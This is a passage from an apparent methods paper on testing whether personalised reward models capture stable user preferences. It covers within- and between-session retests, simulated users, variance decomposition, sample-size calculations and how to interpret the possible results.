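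The formula also underestimates change if preferences change mostly on close pairs. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with no errors and no changes in preference, and the other half are close, with a 20% error rate and changes in 25% of preferences. Across all pairs, 12.5% of preferences changed, but the disagreement rates are 16% within sessions and 20.5% between them, so the formula gives only 6.6%. Calculating the change separately for easy and close pairs, then averaging, gives the right answer.

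Some violations of the method's assumptions show up in the data. If the assumptions hold, users should switch from the first response to the second within a session as often as the other way round, and should contradict themselves less than half the time. Many more switches in one direction would suggest that practice or tiredness is changing the answers. Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, simulated data from 57 models, some of which broke the assumptions, and found that the analysis withstood certain violations.

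### Choosing the interval between sessions

Randomly assigning users to repeat the comparisons after either three days or four weeks helps separate lasting change from daily fluctuation. If preferences vary from day to day without a trend, both groups should change their choices about equally often, whereas if preferences drift gradually, the four-week group should change more.

In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) model gradual drift in people's choices between bets, because earlier studies found fewer reversals between sessions that were close together. They also explain that each choice must appear twice in every session, because with only one showing, researchers can't tell whether a reversal between sessions is a mistake or a change of mind.

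### Simulated users who make mistakes

Simulated users with known, fixed weights can show how much models of the same person would disagree if that person's preferences never changed. The simulated users should make random errors, unlike the artificial responder in the kidney study.

To run the simulation, researchers give each simulated user plausible weights and the same pairs that a real user saw, then generate answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. They scale the weights until simulated users contradict themselves as often as real users do within a session, here 18% of the time. They then fit models to the simulated answers the same way they fit them to the real ones.

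Suppose the simulated users' models agree on 67% of new pairs, both within and between sessions. If the real users' models agree on 67% within a session but only 61% between sessions, the users' preferences probably changed. If they agree on 61% in both cases, change between sessions doesn't explain the lower agreement. The users' choices may depend on something the model's features leave out.

A second simulation should change 12.5% of preferences between sessions, to check that the analysis recovers that figure. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, ran a similar check on models of learning and decision-making before retesting people two weeks later. They simulated answers from known parameters and refitted the models to those answers. They recovered most parameters accurately, but for one, the correlation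 between the known and refitted values was only about 0.46, so a poor retest result for that parameter would be weak evidence that people had changed.

In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) found that his model of how people judge faces did not improve when he allowed some people's tastes to run opposite to the majority's. He also simulated participants who had such tastes and were as inconsistent as the real ones, and the method detected those tastes. Noisy answers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the null result.

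Language models playing characters are less suitable for this, because they have their own unknown inconsistencies. In tests by Shen and colleagues, swapping the order of the two responses reversed 14 to 30% of their judgements, depending on the character and task. For one comparison between two medical characters, paraphrasing a character's description raised the rate from 49% to 73%.

Running a method several times on the same answers doesn't test the user's consistency. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports average accuracy over three runs with different random seeds, on benchmarks with constructed or simulated users. Changing the seed shows only how much the result depends on chance in training.

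### Dividing up the variation

Generalisability theory is a way to estimate how much each part of a measurement contributes to the variation in the results. It treats answers as points on an evenly spaced scale, so users in this study should also mark the strength of each preference on a slider. For two-way choices, researchers can fit a logistic model with the same sources of variation.

If y is how strongly a user prefers response A to response B, the model is

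y = average + user + pair + occasion + format + interactions + residual.

An interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on another. The "user × pair" interaction, for example, is how far a user's view of a pair differs from everyone else's. If researchers assign the labels A and B at random, the effects of user, occasion and format on their own should be close to zero, so the important components are the ones below. The percentages are invented for illustration:

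| Source of variation | Share | What a large share would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair | 30% | People mostly prefer the same responses, so a pooled model works well |
| User × pair | 20% | Users have lasting personal tastes |
| Pair × format | 5% | The format shifts everyone's preferences in the same way |
| User × pair × occasion | 10% | Personal tastes change between sessions |
| User × pair × format | 10% | The format affects users differently |
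| Residual | 25% | Users answer inconsistently within a session |

Only the user × pair component, at 20%, is lasting personal taste, and a reward model can learn only the part of it that its features describe. The other user-specific components and the residual add up to 45%. The reliability of a single answer as a measure of personal taste is therefore 20/(20 + 45), or 0.31.

Repeating a question in one session reduces only the residual. Averaging over s sessions, f formats and n answers in total gives

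reliability = 20 / (20 + 10/s + 10/f + 25/n).

Four answers in one session and one format raise the reliability to 0.43. Spreading four answers over two sessions and two formats raises it to 0.55.

Kishore found the same pattern in simulated data on AI models grading students' writing. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt looked consistent, with a reliability of about 0.93. When he also counted differences between models and prompts as error, the reliability of a single score was 0.74. Five runs raised it only to 0.78, while one run each from two models with two prompts raised it to 0.88.

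Whether format effects count as error depends on the claim. If the assistant will learn only from side-by-side clicks and the developer only wants to predict more of them, the 10% of variance from the user × pair × format interaction is part of what the model should learn. The reliability of a single answer then rises from 0.31 to 30/65, or 0.46. If the developer claims to know what the user likes in general, that 10% is error.

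This analysis also needs the two showings per session. *Development and validation of immediate self-feedback very short answer questions* analysed 94 medical students who answered ten questions on two occasions. The residual was the largest variance component, at 55%. Because each student answered each question only once per occasion, the residual combines random error with changes in how particular students answered particular questions. Showing each question twice on each occasion would have separated the two.

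An estimate based on only two formats is also very imprecise. Kishore's intervals were extremely wide for components estimated from three models or four prompts. A study with two formats should therefore report the difference between them and avoid conclusions about formats in general.

### What to report

Researchers should report repeat agreement separately for pairs repeated within a session, between sessions, with swapped positions, with new wording and in a new format. They should also subtract each pair's average answer from the individual answers before calculating correlations, because otherwise widely shared preferences make individuals look consistent. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) did this for 2,058 people who answered 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart, and found a correlation of 0.61.

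For user weights, the study should report the correlation between sessions alongside the correlation for simulated users, since estimation error lowers both. Pike and colleagues also fitted both sessions in one model that estimated the correlation directly, which raised average reliability from 0.43 to 0.64. The higher figure better estimates how stable people's preferences are, while the lower one is closer to the reliability an assistant would get if it refitted its weights from scratch each time.

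Researchers should report model agreement separately for models from the same session and models from different sessions. They should also give both models the same prompts and candidate responses, and record how often the models select the same response. If one user's two models select the same response 60% of the time and different users' models do so 55% of the time, most of the agreement between the one user's models does not reflect personal taste.

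Finally, the study should compare the user's own model with a non-personalised model and with models fitted to other users. Neither comparison is enough by itself, as these invented accuracies show:

| User's own model | Other users' models | Non-personalised model | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 66% | 63% | The fitting improved the model, but in a way that suits everyone |
| 64% | 58% | 65% | The model learned something personal, but the user is better off without it |
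| 68% | 62% | 65% | Personalisation helps this user |

A personalised model can be stable but improve predictions only slightly. When Higashi fitted two models to different judgements by the same person, the models' descriptions of that person agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.77. But using the description raised the correlation between predicted and actual judgements only from 0.30 to 0.34.

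### How many users

Suppose researchers expect 80% repeat agreement and want a 95% interval of 5 percentage points either side. If every repeat were independent, they would need

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 repeats.

Repeats from the same user aren't independent, however. With m repeats per user and a correlation of ρ between them, the total required grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Eight repeats with a correlation of 0.1 give a factor of 1.7, so the study needs about 418 repeats, or 52 users:

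| Repeats per user | Users needed | Total repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 246 | 246 |
| 4 | 80 | 320 |
| 8 | 52 | 418 |
| 16 | 38 | 615 |
| 32 | 32 | 1,009 |

If the correlation between a user's repeats is 0.1, the study needs at least 25 users, however many repeats each provides. If the correlation is 0.3, the study needs 95 users with eight repeats each. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) found a similar limit when people rated emojis that AI systems had added to sentences. With three raters, no number of sentences would have made the comparison of systems reliable enough, but 27 raters would have been enough with the existing 290 sentences.

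The calculation treats all pairs as equally difficult. If every user saw the same eight pairs, the result might depend on whether those pairs were close calls. Drawing each user's eight pairs from a pool of 40 reduces this risk, and about ten users would still judge each pair, which is enough to compare their tastes.

With 52 users at each retest interval, an estimate that 12.5% of preferences changed would have a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 18%, if the factor of 1.7 applies here too. That is precise enough to detect change in a group, but eight pairs per user are too few to tell whether a particular user's preferences have changed.

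Measuring how much personalisation improves accuracy takes far more data than measuring repeat agreement, so a study that measures repeat agreement well could still miss a small gain in accuracy. If a user's own model and the non-personalised one make different predictions on 20% of pairs, estimating the difference in accuracy to within 2 points requires about 1,900 independent test comparisons.

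### Dropout, fatigue and cost

Everyone answers some pairs twice in the first session, so researchers can check whether people who skip the second session were less consistent than those who return. Researchers should use separate checks to exclude inattentive users, such as a pair with one nonsensical response, because excluding people who contradict themselves would artificially raise repeat agreement.

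This study asks for 44 comparisons per session, which may tire users. To detect fatigue, researchers can check whether users contradict themselves more on pairs that repeat late in the session. Average ratings aren't enough, because they can stay level while individual answers become more random. Broukhim and colleagues' participants got faster over 20 comparisons, but their average ratings didn't drift.

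Cost is the usual objection to retesting. To end up with 104 users, 52 at each interval, researchers would need to recruit about 231 if a tenth fail the attention check and half of the rest return. Paying them would cost around $4,500, not counting recruitment fees. This estimate uses the $14 an hour that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid participants and sessions of about 58 minutes, at 79 seconds per comparison.

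Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that even a small set of repeated questions is informative. A company with thousands of users could repeat one pair for each of 246 users and measure how often they give the same answer twice, to within 5 percentage points. This would show how noisy the labels are, but not whether the fitted models are stable.

### What each pattern of results would mean

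The full study can distinguish situations that call for different fixes. In this table, "expected" means the level of agreement found for simulated users with fixed weights:

| Repeated answers | Models fitted to new answers | Most likely conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | Agree, and beat both the non-personalised model and other users' models | The system has learned a steady personal taste |
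| Stable | Agree, but do no better than other users' models | The system has learned what most people like |
| Stable | Disagree about as much as expected | Ten answers are too few, or the questions are poorly chosen |
| Stable | Disagree more than expected, even within a session | The model's features miss something the user cares about |
| Unstable within a session, but no worse between sessions | Disagree about as much as expected | The user has weak preferences or none, and more labels help only if they are weak |
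| Stable within a session, unstable between sessions | Agree within a session, disagree between sessions | Preferences changed, so the system should favour recent answers or learn what the user wants in different situations |
| Stable until the wording or format changes | Agree within one format, disagree across formats | The developer must decide which question matches how people will use the assistant |
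| Unstable | Agree, but do no better than other users' models | The starting assumptions or other people's labels determine the model, and the user's answers barely affect it |
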